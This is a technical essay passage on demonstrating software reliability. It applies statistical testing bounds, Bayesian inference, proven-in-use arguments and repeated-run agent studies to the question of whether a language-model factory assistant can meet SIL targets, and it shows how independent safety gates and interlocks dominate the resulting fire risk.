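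If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it survives another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. A higher probability requires strong confidence from some other source, and they doubted that good development methods supply it. Even if a method has succeeded in nine projects out of nine, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds in the tenth is 10/11, or 91%.

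They recommended designing plants so that no complex software needs extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines already took this approach by not letting engineers assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. This limit led engineers to use separate and redundant safety mechanisms.

Both papers deal mainly with stricter requirements than most factories have. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour, which corresponds to SIL 3 and SIL 4. SIL 1 and SIL 2 fall in their moderate range, where the table's figures are very hard to reach with one device but achievable with a large fleet.

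### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. Bayesian methods combine that initial belief with the test results, but they normally require engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly do. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

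Suppose they are 90% sure that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and they want to show that it fails on at most one in 1,000. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. After *n* demands without a failure, their confidence that the program meets the target is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

Engineers who start out 90% sure reach 95% after about 830 demands, compared with 3,000 under the 3/*n* rule. They need 3,270 demands if they start out 50% sure and 5,710 if they start out 10% sure. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence. Engineers may have good grounds for being 90% sure of a short interlock that they have analysed line by line. A language model's training record and benchmark scores don't provide comparable grounds.

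Showing a low failure rate is even harder when the tests are related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the software. Good results eventually lower that confidence, plausibly because a long run of successes can also mean that the tests were too alike.

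Another version of the method builds up the claim in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes it for airliners. The first certificate needs to cover only a few aircraft for, say, six months, and that experience then supports certifying a larger fleet for the next six. Such a plan needs the probability that the software will keep running without failure, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case values for this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also cites ways to carry evidence across an update, assuming the new version is an improvement.

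The staged argument for airliners relies on a real chance that the software contains no faults. It may therefore work for a gate with 12 rules, but not for a language model that has already misread commands in testing, since that model clearly has faults.

### Evidence from past use

Manufacturers can also argue that a component is "proven in use". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts this argument for machine learning, but only if the software file and the processor are unchanged and the record of use is long, for example a year or more under IEC 61508. Schäbe and Braband add that the old and new environments must be similar and the record must include all hours of use and all failures.

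They illustrate the conditions with two accidents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They roughly estimate that it had run for 50,000 accident-free hours before the first overdose, a sixth of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1. One of its faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Users of a factory assistant will also change their habits, for example by shortening their requests as they get used to it.

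The other accident was the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance unit came from Ariane 4, which failed on three of its 116 flights between 1988 and 2003, all for other reasons. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the unit's software crashed on values that Ariane 4 had never produced. An assistant's clean record on one paint line is similarly weak evidence that it will be reliable on a line with different ovens.

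The hardest condition for language models to meet may be that every failure is recorded. When a model drops a minus sign and the motor speeds up, the log still shows a successful write. A year without recorded failures may therefore include failures that nobody noticed.

### Faster tests and rare cases

A model that receives ten commands an hour is idle most of the time, so testers can feed it commands much faster than operators do. One dangerous failure in a million hours is one in 10 million commands, and testers must run 30 million commands without a dangerous error to show that the rate is lower. At 1.2 seconds per command, the test takes 417 days on one computer or three weeks on 20.

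Butler and Finelli acknowledged this exception. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system against their aircraft requirement would take 1.14 million years if it receives ten inputs a second in normal use, but only 32 years if it receives one an hour. They cautioned that slower systems usually need longer for each test, and that testers also have to check the answers.

Checking the answers is the bigger obstacle for a language model. A person who takes ten seconds to judge each answer would need 83,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to judge 30 million. A program or another model could do the judging, but its own mistakes would limit what the test can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, likewise argue that for simulation in general, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts now concern the test set-up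 and how it recognises a failure. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Testers can save effort with importance sampling, which means choosing rare, risky cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes during a conveyor jam. A random sample of a million requests would contain about 1,000 from jams. If testers instead collect 1,000 jam requests and the model makes no dangerous errors on them, its rate of dangerous errors during jams is below 0.3%. Since jams account for a thousandth of all requests, they contribute fewer than three dangerous errors per million requests.

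This assumes that the testers know which cases are risky and how often they occur. If jams are ten times as common as the testers thought, they contribute ten times as much to the failure rate as calculated. The calculation also omits cases that nobody thought of, so testers still need an ordinary random sample.

Without the correction, a search for failures doesn't give a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a failing example proves only that failure is possible. The number of known faults doesn't give a rate either. Zhao cites a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

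### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Recent studies have begun to measure whether language-model agents succeed repeatedly at the same task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.5 9B, which would fit on an industrial PC, succeeded in 5.7% of attempts, or 13.3% after further training on such tasks. In many failed attempts, the agent made valid changes to the records and then finished without any sign of trouble.

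If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be the single-attempt success rate raised to the 20th power. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives this formula for repeated runs of one task and notes that real agents often deviate from it. For Claude Opus 5, the formula predicts 20 straight successes on 0.03% of tasks, but the actual figure is 47.5%. The model's failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks. This helps a plant that can identify and exclude those tasks, but 20 successes on a task are weak evidence that it is safe to include, because by the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule they show only that the failure probability is below 14%.

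Other studies also found that one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is encouraging for factory hardware, although a model can be consistently wrong. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) provides formulas for the uncertainty in such measurements.

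Two earlier papers tried to connect AI error rates with safety standards. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares AI error rates with the SIL bands. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from aviation limits, such as one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, and relates them to the performance of a trained component. Neither gives a failure rate for a language model that a manufacturer could use for a SIL claim.

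Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, calculate the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. Their method weights test results by how often each kind of task occurs, and gives a range of probabilities because prior beliefs are uncertain. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover assistants that remember earlier conversations. Zhao compares language-model reliability directly with the failure probability in IEC 61508, but describes the result as a research agenda. Zhao's example target is for a customer-service model to fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would show that a model meets this target.

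### The same model behind a gate

Suppose a model receives ten commands an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, and 1% of the wrong ones are hazardous. It then issues 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous commands an hour, or 8.8 a year. If no protection blocks these commands, their hourly rate is 1,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

If a gate, an interlock or a safety circuit has to stop these commands, each command is a demand on that protection. Because 8.8 demands a year is above the threshold of one a year, the standard measures the protection by its own dangerous failures per hour, not by the model's error rate. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that, for a single component, this measure is the rate of undetected dangerous failures.

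The table applies this to the oven's separate cut-off, which has 0.004 undetected dangerous failures a year and is tested annually. It assumes that every hazardous command would cause a fire if the cut-off had failed.

| Commands the model gets wrong | Hazardous commands per year | Average time between fires |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 250 years |
| 1% | 8.8 | 280 years |
| 0.1% | 0.88 | 750 years |
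| 0.01% | 0.088 | 5,900 years |

With 8.8 hazardous commands a year, the next one arrives on average about six weeks after the cut-off fails, usually long before the annual test. A model that issued ten times as many would barely increase the number of fires, because almost every failure of the cut-off already leads to one. Engineers therefore need to show that the protection is reliable, and for that they have failure rates for the hardware and a program short enough to analyse completely.

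A much better model reduces the number of fires, but a plant that relies on this reduction has to prove it. At this rate, operators give 87,600 commands a year. To show at most one hazardous command a year, testers need to run about 263,000 representative commands through the model without a hazardous error. This takes less than four days of computing, plus the work of judging the answers. It is far more realistic than running the 30 million commands needed to show that the model alone meets SIL 2.

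The model's accuracy can also determine which limit applies to the safety circuit. If engineers credit an ordinary gate with a tenfold reduction in demands, the most that IEC 61511 allows for such equipment, the circuit behind the gate receives 0.88 demands a year when the model's error rate is 1%. If the error rate rises to 1.2%, the circuit receives 1.05 demands a year and has to meet the hourly limit, because the rate is now above one a year. An update to the model can therefore invalidate the calculation for a safety circuit that has not changed.

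These figures also assume that the protection fails for reasons unrelated to the command, such as a stuck relay. But a missing rule lets the same hazardous command through every time. If the gate and the safety circuit both lack a rule for 1 in 100 hazardous commands, one gets through every 11 years, however reliable the hardware is. Reducing the model's errors would make this rarer, but adding the missing rule would prevent it.

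The other 99% of the wrong commands, about 870 a year, are not hazardous, but they spoil batches, waste energy or send a technician to the wrong machine. A SIL for the protection does not limit their number, which depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy.
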